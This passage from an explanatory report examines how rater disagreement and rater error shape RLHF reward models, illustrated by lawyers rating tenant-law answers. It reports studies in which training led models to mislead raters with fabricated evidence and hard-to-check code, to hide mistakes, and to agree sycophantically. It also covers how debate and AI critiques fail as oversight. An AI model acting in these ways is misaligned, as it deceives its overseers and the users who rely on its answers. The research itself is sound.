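An answer's win rate is the share of its comparisons with the other two answers that it wins. Voting theorists call a ranking by win rate a Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers in the same order. The best-fitting reward model's predicted win rates match the observed ones, and an answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate. The plain answer therefore ranks first, even though seven lawyers would have lost only one point each from the warning and the other three would have gained nine each, because a comparison records only which answer a lawyer preferred.

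Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average values from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The three lawyers would have made the same choices even if they had considered the missing warning a minor flaw, as long as they still preferred the referral. A developer who wants to know how seriously they take the risk has to ask them.

One advantage of ignoring intensity is that a lawyer who treats every missing disclaimer as a catastrophe gets only one vote in a Borda count, whereas she could dominate an average. Preference learning also still ranks answers by average value when hidden context, such as ordinary carelessness, adds the same kind of random error to every answer.

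Unfortunately, the ranking also depends on which other answers the lawyers compared. If the developer adds a second bare referral in different words, the warning's win rate rises to 0.77 while the plain answer's stays at 0.70, so the warning overtakes the plain answer even though no lawyer has changed their mind about either. The seven lawyers who prefer the plain answer could put it back on top by falsely marking both referrals above the warning. Raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as voters do under a Borda count.

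The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any answer any score. Real training data often has only two answers per question, in which case the Borda count is just a majority vote. The reward model then has to generalise from other questions, which the theorem does not cover.

### Soft labels and rewards with a spread

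The simplest change is to keep the proportions of the vote. A soft label records that 70% of the lawyers preferred the plain answer to the warning, where a majority label would record only that it won. If $p$ is that share and $d$ is the gap between the two scores, training minimises

$$-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

which is lowest at $d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or 0.85 for the lawyers. With a majority label, training would keep widening the gap. Soft labels require several raters per pair, and the reward model still produces one score per answer. They have the same effect as entering all ten votes as separate pairs, so the Borda result still applies.

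*Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses the same idea to train AI judges to predict the full distribution of people's judgments. It contrasts this with the Dawid–Skene model of 1979, which infers one true label by estimating how reliable each rater is. Dawid–Skene is useful when some raters are careless, but it could treat the three worried lawyers as unreliable because they keep disagreeing with the other seven.

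Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that returns a distribution of scores for each answer. It trains on ordinary comparisons and does not need the raters' identities. In one version the output is a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the chance that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed score levels.

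Anonymous votes can reveal a spread in an answer's score because a single score for each answer often cannot fit the votes. The plain answer beats both the warning and the referral 70% of the time. With single scores, the warning and the referral would therefore be equally good, but the warning always beats the referral. A wide spread for the plain answer explains all three results. If the plain answer has a mean of 5.7 and a standard deviation of 10, while the warning and the referral have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.3, the formula gives the plain answer a 68% chance of beating the warning and a 72% chance of beating the referral. It gives the warning a 99% chance of beating the referral.

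The developer can then rank answers by a low percentile of the distribution, which penalises answers that some raters strongly dislike. At the tenth percentile, the warning scores 0.6, the referral −0.4 and the plain answer −7.1. The warning now ranks first, but the bare referral also moves above the plain answer. A legal chatbot trained this way could drift towards telling everyone to see a lawyer.

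Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset in which raters were instructed to choose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They did not include the instructions in the reward model's input. To measure hidden context, they calculated the share of variation in the scores that came from the answers, a figure similar to the ICC. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined.

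They also used jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of these prompts. Ranking by the first percentile of the fixed-level version cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy at identifying the more helpful answer to harmless prompts fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without the low percentile, the new model preferred the harmful answer for 32.1% of jailbreak prompts, more than the ordinary model did, so the benefit came from using the spread cautiously. Nobody trained a policy on the scores, so the results apply only to reward models. Mixing two known instructions is also a cruder form of hidden context than a split between schools of lawyers.

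*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined disagreement among people who rated the same answers. Its reward distributions more often had several peaks when the ratings were polarised. This could help a developer find contested answers, but the peaks do not show whether the raters had different standards or some had made a mistake.

### A reward for each group

If the developer knows who made each judgment, it can train a separate reward model for each rater or group. It then gets a score from each model and can see when one group of lawyers values the plain answer highly and another rejects it. This works only if each rater or group judges enough pairs to train a model.

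Some methods reduce this burden by sharing most of the model. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* infers a variable that represents each user's preferences and makes the reward depend on it. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of judgments about humanitarian aid, learns several sets of weights and uses recorded facts about the context to determine how much each set counts. Its validation used a synthetic population, so the results are not evidence about real experts.

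*PrefMoE* (2026) tested a reward model with several specialised parts, though on simulated control tasks rather than text. The model barely outperformed a rival without such parts when there were 10 raters with fairly similar preferences, but it was well ahead with 100 raters whose preferences varied more, even though the total number of compared pairs was the same. Legal panels are usually small, so a developer may gain little from this approach unless the lawyers differ consistently and each rates many answers.

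Once each group $g$ has its own reward $r_g$, a developer can train the policy to make the worst-off group's expected reward as high as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]$$

In the example, the lower of the two groups' values is 0 for the plain answer, 7 for the warning and 2 for the referral, so training favours the warning. Training would favour it even if only one lawyer in a hundred wanted it. This protects a minority that has noticed a real danger, but it gives the same power to a minority that is wrong.

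It also requires scores that can be compared across groups, which preference pairs do not provide. The pairs determine only the gaps between a group's scores, so adding 5 to all of one group's scores fits the data equally well but may change which group counts as worst off. The developer therefore has to choose a common zero, for instance by measuring each group's gain over the starting model's answers, and decide how many of one group's points equal one of another's.

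*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* has the weaker aim of finding policies that cannot be improved for one group without becoming worse for another. It reports better results than its baselines. For the ten lawyers, this would rule out the bare referral, which both groups like less than the warning. Both the warning and the plain answer would remain, so somebody would still have to decide which group to satisfy.

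### Uncertain labels from psychiatric experts

*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) used clinicians' disagreement to produce uncertain labels. Its dataset has 203 questions from psychiatric practice, each with five options. The team made 57 deliberately ambiguous, including questions about whether to admit a patient involuntarily and how to bill for a visit. Eight experts rated the options for these 57 questions from 0 to 100, producing 657 sets of ratings, or about 11.5 per question.

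Lamparth and colleagues turned the ratings into comparisons and fitted a Bradley–Terry model with two additional numbers for each rater $a$:

$$P(i \text{ over } j \mid a) = \sigma\big(\gamma_a + \alpha_a(\beta_i-\beta_j)\big)$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the strength of option $i$, $\alpha_a$ measures how sharply the rater separates options, and $\gamma_a$ is an offset meant to capture habits such as breaking ties. The final label is a set of five probabilities, calculated from the $\beta$ values alone, that shows how strongly the panel favoured each option but not which clinicians held which view. The offset is also hard to interpret, because if two options are equally strong and $\gamma_a$ is 1, the formula gives each a 73% chance of beating the other.

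After Lamparth and colleagues fitted the model, one expert identified options that were factually wrong or violated clinical procedure, one or two in most questions, and the team set their probabilities to zero. To check the labels, the team looked at where they ranked the question writer's preferred answer. It was always in the top three, but an ordinary Bradley–Terry model sometimes ranked it lower. The team acknowledges that this is not an ideal test.

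They suggest that developers could train on the probabilities as soft labels, but they used the dataset only to test existing models. Across 21 models, many of them now several generations old, average accuracy was 77% on diagnosis but 51% on triage and 44% on documentation, the two ambiguous categories. Only the single best option counted as correct, so a model could lose marks in those categories for choosing an option that several clinicians favoured.

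### Physicians who split and models that do not

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 50 clinical dilemmas to 25 US-based physicians and 12 language models. Each case offers two medically reasonable recommendations, such as discharging a psychiatric patient or holding them involuntarily. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 candidates they reviewed. Each physician answered every case once, and each model answered every case ten times.

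Chandak and colleagues measured the split on each case with binary entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share that chose the first recommendation. Entropy is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 for an even split. The physicians' median was 0.855, equivalent to 18 of them choosing one option and seven the other. For 11 of the 12 models the median was zero, so in at least half the cases they gave the same recommendation all ten times. Nor did the models vary more on the cases that divided the physicians more.

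The first figure compares 25 people with one another, while the second compares a model with itself. Nobody asked one physician the same question ten times, so an individual physician might have been just as consistent. Chandak and colleagues also compared how the 12 models prioritized values such as patient autonomy and avoiding harm, and found no significant difference in diversity between the models and the physicians. But a patient normally consults only one chatbot, and many people will get the same view from a popular one.

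RLHF can make a policy more uniform than its raters. Suppose physicians split 55–45 over two recommendations, the starting model gives each equally often, and $\beta$, the penalty strength from the training objective, is 0.1. The reward gap that best fits this split is 0.20, so training multiplies the odds of the majority's recommendation by $e^{0.20/0.1} = e^{2.0}$, and the policy gives it 88% of the time. This may contribute to the consistency Chandak and colleagues found, but they tested only deployed models, so their results cannot establish the cause.

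A developer could train a model to reproduce the physicians' proportions by answering at random, recommending one option in 55% of conversations and the other in 45%. This would help predict how a panel will vote, but it would be poor advice, because two patients with the same illness and wishes could receive opposite recommendations without learning that doctors disagree. A model could instead use the same information about expert opinion to help both patients decide, by telling them about the split and explaining which considerations favour each option.

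The tested models did part of this. Their answers mentioned an average of 86% of the relevant values, on a score that weights both sides of a case equally. But an answer can mention autonomy and safety without telling a patient that many physicians would recommend the other option. About 99% of the answers still recommended one option even when the researchers removed the instruction to choose.

The physicians in the study were a convenience sample, and the cases were selected to be difficult, so the entropy is weak evidence about routine medicine. OpenAI partly funded the research, and its model was one of those tested.

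### Reasons, precedent and review

Courts also have to act when qualified people disagree. A judge chooses an outcome and gives reasons, and later judges can follow the decision, distinguish it from the case before them, or sometimes overrule it. Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that AI developers should borrow from this process. The essay is about aligning AI with human values in general, but its proposal can apply to expert raters.

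Caputo builds on a method called case-based reasoning. Its developers collected legal questions from an online forum and asked legal experts how an AI should respond to each. The experts also discussed which facts would change their preference, such as the user's location or whether a child was involved. A language model then changed those facts to create variations on each case, and members of the public judged the responses.

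Caputo proposes that people decide such cases and give their reasons, without having to agree on a general theory, so that the decisions become fixed points for later ones. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for an outcome that people accept for different underlying reasons. Caputo also wants protection for minority views and a way to correct how a model extends past decisions, much as Congress can pass a law to reverse a court's reading of a statute.

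In the example of the ten lawyers, the process would begin by asking the three who insist on the warning for their reasons. They might explain that it matters when the landlord has offered part of the money. The panel could then rule that an answer must include the warning if the tenant mentions a partial payment, and may omit it otherwise. Both the lawyers concerned with brevity and those concerned with risk could accept this. If a later tenant reports a partial bank transfer instead of a cheque, a reviewer would consider whether the same reasoning applies. The panel could withdraw the ruling if the law changes.

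Deciding who sits on the panel is harder. Caputo would let the public choose which facts matter, because leaving the choice to experts excludes other perspectives. This seems reasonable for deciding whether a chatbot should draft legal letters or send people to a lawyer, since the users have to live with the choice. But a public vote cannot establish whether cashing a cheque settles a claim in a particular state. A panel hired by a developer would also lack the authority of a court, and nobody could appeal its rulings unless the developer created a way to do so.

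The cost would be substantial but not prohibitive. If three lawyers each spent 90 minutes discussing a case and writing reasons, one ruling would cost $450 to $675 at the rates Mercor advertises to lawyers. A thousand rulings would cost $450,000 to $675,000, about as much as the smaller preference-data contract that Lambert describes. Reviewing old rulings would add to the cost every year.

A collection of rulings also needs a rule for deciding which past case resembles a new one, because any two cases are alike in many ways. Sunstein came to accept that analogies need general principles to guide them. When Caputo wrote, nobody had used case-based reasoning to train a language model. Caputo has since begun working with its developers, so an independent test would be especially useful.

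### Which remedy for which disagreement

Before choosing a remedy, a developer has to find out why the raters disagreed. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies when preference data can reveal this. Raters may have lasting differences, or they may seem to disagree only because the form made them choose when they had no clear preference. Adding the options "equally good", "both wrong" and "depends on a missing fact" to the form, with a line for the reason, would separate many of these cases before training.

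If the reason reveals a plain mistake, such as a misread date, the developer should correct the label, because a more elaborate reward model would only learn the mistake more precisely.

If labels conflict because the question omits a fact, the developer should add that fact. Labels from before and after the change in the tenant's deadline look like a dispute between experts when the questions have no dates. Once the questions include the date and the state, the labels no longer conflict and one reward model can learn both rules. The chatbot then needs the same facts from the user and should ask for any she hasn't provided.

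When the law is unsettled, as when courts have split on whether a text message counts as written notice, the reference answer should explain both views, list the courts that have adopted each, and include advice on what a tenant should do until the question is settled. Raters can check such an answer for accuracy even if they would decide the question differently.

When lawyers disagree about how cautious or friendly a chatbot should be, they are disagreeing about what kind of service to offer. Developers can use separate reward models to see what each approach would produce, and in some cases they could let the user choose between them.

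### When the minority is wrong

Preserving disagreement can also preserve errors. If two of the ten lawyers have missed the change in the law, a soft label gives the old limit 20% support. A chatbot trained to report expert disagreement might then tell the tenant that lawyers differ over the deadline, although the statute is clear. If those two lawyers form a separate group, training for the worst-off group could stop the chatbot from giving the correct answer because they reject it.

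Lamparth and colleagues avoided much of this problem by removing plainly wrong options and keeping the disagreement over the rest. They relied on one expert's judgment to do this, and that expert could also be mistaken. Requiring raters to cite a source would help with the tenant's deadline, because a lawyer who looks up the statute will probably find the amendment.

Averaging can also hide errors. If eight lawyers had missed the amendment and two had read it, a majority label would record the old limit as correct and hide the only evidence of the mistake. A developer who kept the individual votes could notice the split and have someone check the statute.

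This reply is weaker when there is nothing to look up. Jafari and colleagues found that the psychiatrists in their study had coherent reasons for rating answers differently, but a coherent approach can still be bad for patients. To decide whether to include each approach in the training data, researchers would need to know how people fared after receiving the answers that psychiatrists who take that approach prefer.

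## Wrong answers that persuade raters

A rater may approve a wrong answer because its error is hard to find, and training then makes similar answers more common. In the tenant's case, a lawyer with little time could approve answer B because she remembers the 45-day limit, which was right until last year. The citation and the draft letter give her no reason to look up the statute.

Persuading raters with a wrong answer differs from sycophancy, in which a model agrees with the user's stated view. The tenant never said what she thought the limit was, so the model had no view to agree with. A researcher can tell the two failures apart by deleting the user's opinion from a question and checking whether the wrong answer changes. Raters like confident wording, which can make a wrong answer more persuasive, but a fabricated quotation can do the same for a cautiously worded answer.

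### Why training would favour hidden errors

The argument has three premises: raters miss some errors, the policy can produce more of these errors, and the reward model scores them as highly as correct work. The first is hardly in doubt. The third largely follows from it, since the reward model learns from the raters' choices. Whether the policy will produce more errors that raters miss depends on the model and the task.

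Suppose a starting model answers half of all questions correctly, makes an obvious mistake on 40% and makes a hidden mistake on 10%. Obvious mistakes earn a reward of 0, while correct answers and hidden mistakes both earn 1. With $\beta$ at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of either one, relative to an obvious mistake, by $e^{1/0.5}$, or about 7.4. The last column shows what happens if raters prefer the hidden mistakes and give them a reward of 1.5.

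| | Starting model | Trained, equal reward | Trained, hidden mistakes preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 76% | 61% |
| Obvious mistake | 40% | 8% | 7% |
| Hidden mistake | 10% | 15% | 33% |

With equal rewards, training achieves most of what the developer wanted and raises accuracy by 26 points. But about two in three of the remaining mistakes are now hidden, up from one in five. A lawyer who checks the model's work by looking for its familiar mistakes would find few of them and might conclude that the model is more reliable than it is.

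### Testing raters before and after training

Earlier studies mostly produced misleading models on purpose, by prompting them to deceive or training them on bad examples. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF would make models misleading when nobody intended it to. In a reading task, the model received a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. In a programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every official test (34 on average).

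For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because a pilot study had found that raters usually relied on two or three simple tests of their own. This reward's correlation with raters' judgments was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

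The raters were 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers and editors, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model wrote an answer before or after training. They had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage on the screen, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run.

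| | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the false-positive rate, calculated only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. With the task-specific reward, raters' accuracy ended below chance. These figures also imply that raters became worse at recognising right answers. If about half the answers were right both before and after training, a rise of only 6.0 points in approval and 15.6 points in rating errors means that the approval rate for right answers fell by roughly 10 points.

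The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setup, so a few gullible raters cannot explain the result. Raters also did not try less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds against 540).

The model fabricated evidence both before and after training, but its fabrications were more believable afterward. Before training, it sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other, while the trained model argued consistently for one answer. The trained model's programs were also more tangled, so raters relied on testing them, and wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests.

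Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness. Those policies gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made wrong answers more persuasive.

### Missing passages and a partial replication

Researchers who had planned to build on this experiment later examined its code and found that, in the reading task, the reward model never received the passage. The policy received only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000. Using GPT-4o as a checker, the critics classified the shortened text as insufficient to answer the question in 86% to 89% of cases. If the policy lacks the text it needs to find the right answer and the reward model cannot check that answer, training can raise the score only by making the argument more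 convincing. When the critics ran the original code, the trained policy chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that raters find hard to read. The critics did not rerun this task, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect there.

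The replication covered one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward. With the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. The researchers then gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, asked the policy to reason before answering, and told the reward model which quotations to trust. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full passage therefore explains most of the gain, while the newer model or the new instructions explain why accuracy stopped falling.

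The original team replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate, because real raters cannot check a long document in the time they have. They also said that many developers shorten texts in training, and that they had never prompted the policy to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. The critics pointed out that the paper does not mention that some passages were shortened and others were missing.

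The critics are probably right that the experiment overstates how much ordinary RLHF misleads raters. But they did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether the corrected policy's wrong answers, 28% of the total, would have fooled people. As in the worked example above, a policy can become much more accurate while its mistakes become harder to spot.

The conditions they criticise are also fairly common in legal work. An ordinary reward model receives the tenant's question and an answer but not the statute, and the policy model may not have been trained on last year's amendment. The experiment suggests what training does in that situation, and the replication suggests giving both models the governing text as a first remedy.

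### Choices that raters did not make

Raters can also miss a change to their own recorded choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online workers to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then justify each choice on a separate page. On one trial in five, the page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. The workers failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One worker had chosen an answer explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which claims that Lucifer is a planet, the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

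The experimenter made the swaps and the workers' original choices were unaffected, so the result does not show that 91% of preference data is wrong. The page showed only one answer, so the workers had to rely on memory to notice a swap. The workers were not professionals, and a lawyer who had spent half an hour on two drafts would probably remember which one she preferred.

The experiment is more worrying for remedies that rely on raters' written reasons, because a rater may have written a fluent reason for whichever answer was on the screen. A reason that quotes the current statute is safer because another person can check it.

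Wu also swapped labels in a public preference dataset to measure how wrong labels affect a reward model. Swapping 16% of them halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers in a small model, and swapping 33% did so in a larger one. At 10%, accuracy at predicting the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 points, which few developers would notice. Swaps did far more harm when concentrated on pairs with similar scores than on clear cases. Persuasive wrong answers may well cause errors on these close pairs, because they look about as good as the right answers.

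### Lay people and lawyers as raters

Lay people can feel more confident acting on ChatGPT's legal advice than on a lawyer's. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, collected an answer from a lawyer and one from ChatGPT to each of 18 questions on UK traffic, planning and property law. Lay participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9. When they did not know the source, ChatGPT averaged 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74. A second experiment repeated the result with a smaller gap, 7.08 against 6.82. Participants who knew the source gave nearly equal ratings.

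In a third experiment, participants tried to identify the source of each answer and did only slightly better than chance. Given one answer of each kind, they would have told them apart correctly 59% of the time. ChatGPT's answers were shorter on average (124 words against 170), so people did not prefer them for being longer. They were also harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality.

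Nobody checked the advice for accuracy, and no lawyers rated it, so the study cannot show that lay people preferred worse advice. They could miss mistakes, though, such as a wrong statute name. In one question, the user said that his father had broken section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law", and ChatGPT repeated the name, which a reader without legal training has no reason to suspect. The lawyer worked out that the notice probably concerned the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained what section 5 of that Act prohibits. Ryan and Hardie's *ChatGPT, I Have a Legal Question?*, an early study, found significant errors in chatbots' answers to common legal problems.

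Lawyers may also miss such errors if nothing prompts them to check each provision. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three language models on the qualifying exam for the Polish tribunal that hears public procurement disputes. It identifies current models' tendency to cite irrelevant or even non-existent provisions as a key weakness. Its marking criteria, taken from the exam committee's documents, give 30 of the 100 points for using provisions that exist and apply, and only 10 for legal language, vocabulary, clarity and general style combined. Raters have to look up the provisions to apply these criteria, but might go by style if they only had to give an overall mark.

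An earlier study put identical questions about everyday legal judgments to lay people and to legal professionals from elite law schools. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that most language models' answers were closer to those of the lay people. This may be useful for predicting what an ordinary person would consider reasonable, but it is a warning for anyone who wants a model to learn a lawyer's scepticism.

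*Whose Gold?* (2026) studied a general dataset in which crowdworkers and screened experts rated the same items. Both groups' labels produced the same ranking of the competing models, so a developer who only needs to find the best model may save money by hiring crowdworkers. The labels on individual items differed much more, and the two experts rating an item disagreed 50.1% of the time. Reward models train on individual labels, so the choice of rater matters more for training than for ranking models.

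It seems sensible for lay people to judge whether advice is clear and they could follow it, and for lawyers to judge whether it is correct. If a single rating covers both clarity and correctness, a clear but wrong answer can score higher than a correct but dense one.

### Access to sources, and more time

A rater who can see the statute has much less need to judge an answer by how it sounds. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people checking information that an AI tool had extracted from documents: the full source text, passages retrieved from it, and explanations written by a language model. People with the retrieved passages judged about as accurately as those with the full text, and worked faster. People with the explanations also worked quickly but were less likely to detect errors.

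Retrieved passages help only if the search finds the right text. A tool that returns last year's statute would make the lawyer more confident in the 45-day limit. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) develops an aid that points out omissions as well as unsupported claims. Catching omissions matters in law because a missing exception can make accurate sentences misleading.

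In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether AI systems could find faulty citations in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with errors they had inserted. GPT-5, using tools over several steps, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct, was only 55.0%. If both figures cover the same set of warnings, about 41% of the warnings were correct, so a lawyer would investigate roughly three false alarms for every two real errors and might start to ignore the warnings.

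Liu and colleagues also found that AI systems and litigants without a subscription to a commercial legal database are at a disadvantage. A freelance rater working from home without one presumably is too. A developer who pays a lawyer $100 an hour but gives her only a free search engine to check cases is wasting some of that money.

More time should help, but the experiments described here do not show by how much, because Wen and colleagues did not vary their time limits. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words and takes about 15 minutes to read, so raters with three minutes could only search it for the disputed point. For each question in the original reading dataset, three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answer. That suggests unhurried readers can do much better, although their majority also defined what counted as correct. Extra time will not help a rater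 who sees no reason to use it, such as a lawyer who already believes that the limit is 45 days.

### Critiques and explanations written by AI

A language model can also write a critique for the rater, pointing out possible errors in an answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that raters may always defer to the model if its explanations are persuasive, which would remove the benefit of having raters.

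*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several forms of assistance for people checking facts. Raters relied too much on the assistant when they saw its verdict along with either its confidence or its evidence and reasoning. Search results alone had no measurable effect, whether the assistant was right or wrong, and raters may have ignored them. Neutral assistance therefore helps only if raters use it.

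*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a pipeline had passed to people because the AI system was unsure of its answer. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the 46 questions the system had got right. On the 76 it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Seeing the model's outputs led people to adopt its wrong answers more often than not. The average gain across all 122 questions was about ten points, but developers hire people mainly for the questions the model gets wrong.

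*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people who received extra help in judging a model's answers did no better overall than people who only consulted the model. In one study, the help was a set of research guidelines written by a language model. Experts considered many of these guidelines unhelpful, so the result may reflect poor advice more than people's failure to use good advice.

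Lawyers may resist bad suggestions better than the participants in these studies did. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that labels suggested by a language model influenced crowdworkers, but left open whether domain experts would be less affected. A developer could test this at little expense by inserting known errors into legal answers, attaching critiques that miss some of them, and counting how many errors lawyers catch with and without the critiques. Wen and colleagues note that most research on assistance to raters has not used the subtle, misleading errors that matter here.

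### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. In the tenant example, one model would defend the 45-day limit and the other the 30-day limit. Quoting the amendment would help the second model's case, and the lawyer would then need to check only that provision. Lawyers already work in a similar way, since a judge in court relies on each side to find the weak points in the other's case.

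*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while advice from a single model lowered it by 1.3%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries that required specialist knowledge. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.61% after the debate (p = 0.028). Accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.56% to 58.43%. The paper reports this as a benefit that carried over, but the p-value of 1.0 provides no evidence of an effect.

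Debate looked less helpful in the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where it reduced over-reliance on the assistant but raters did no better than without help. People probably gain more from debate when they start out badly informed, as they did on the scientific discoveries, than when they can already check a claim themselves. None of the raters in these experiments were lawyers assessing legal advice.

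*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies using debate, with weaker models as judges, to produce the training reward. It cites earlier results from four oversight games, including debate, in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) acknowledges that debate also assumes both sides really oppose each other. If both models learned from old web pages, neither will mention the amendment, and they may spend the debate arguing about the forwarding address. If the courts are split, a debate that must produce a winner will hide the uncertainty that the tenant needs to know about.

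### A second reviewer

A second lawyer who rates the answer without seeing the first lawyer's mark will catch some of the errors that the first one missed. How many depends on whether they tend to miss the same ones. If each approves a wrong answer with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their mistakes, both approve it with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters approved 65.1% of its wrong answers in the reading task. If two such raters had to approve each answer and they erred independently, 42% of the wrong answers would still pass. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, 54% would pass. Persuasive errors are likely to produce a high correlation, because the same fabricated quotation convinces both raters. Requiring two approvals also rejects more good answers. If two lawyers each independently approve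 80% of the right answers, both approve only 64%.

*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a project on detecting medical errors in AI-generated text, used students in medical training and medical experts for the first judgments, then separately recruited 21 medical experts as second reviewers at $130 an hour. The platform used to recruit them tests whether such experts can find factual inaccuracies and supply valid references. Reviewers with different backgrounds may be less likely to miss the same errors, though two doctors can still share an outdated belief.

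A developer can reduce the overlap further by giving the second lawyer the question without the model's answer. She looks up the statute, writes down the limit and the date it took effect, and only then compares what she found with the model's answer. This takes longer than rating the model's answer, perhaps half an hour for the tenant's question, or $50 to $75 at the rates Mercor advertises to lawyers. A developer could reserve it for answers that the first lawyer approved without citing a source.

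## Agreement with the user's stated view

If the tenant writes that she thinks the landlord has 45 days, and the model agrees even though the evidence does not support her view, the model is being sycophantic. It is also being sycophantic if it first gives the right limit and then withdraws it because she objects.

A model can change its answer without being sycophantic. But suppose the tenant insists on 45 days because a friend told her so. The friend's opinion does not change the statute, so the model should keep its answer and explain that the limit changed last year.

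Suppose instead the tenant adds that she gave the landlord her new address only last week. If her state's deadline runs from the day the landlord receives an address, the model should change its answer, because she has supplied a fact that affects the deadline.

The user could also be the landlord's lawyer, asking for the best argument that the old limit applies because the lease predates the amendment. Lawyers often write one-sided arguments, and the model should help. It would be sycophantic if it invented a supporting case or told the lawyer that the argument would probably succeed when courts had already rejected it.

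A model needs to push back only on the tenant who relies on her friend, but a model working for one side can easily agree when it shouldn't. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations over several turns, found that models sometimes adopt a client's account as the premise of their analysis and then use real legal knowledge to support it. Its scoring separates adopting a client's view that has some basis from inventing support for it. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* describes sycophancy as a defect that turns an explanation into an endorsement. A developer can check for this by asking about the same facts once as the tenant and once as the landlord. Both answers should give the same legal limit, which should change only when the developer changes a relevant fact.

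### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model agree with users more often. For questions in which the user's view is false, they divide the starting model's answers into those that agree with the user and those that do not. Training makes agreement more common if the agreeing answers tend to earn higher rewards.

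Let $A$ be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that does not. When optimisation is weak, the share of agreeing answers changes by approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, r) = \frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}$$

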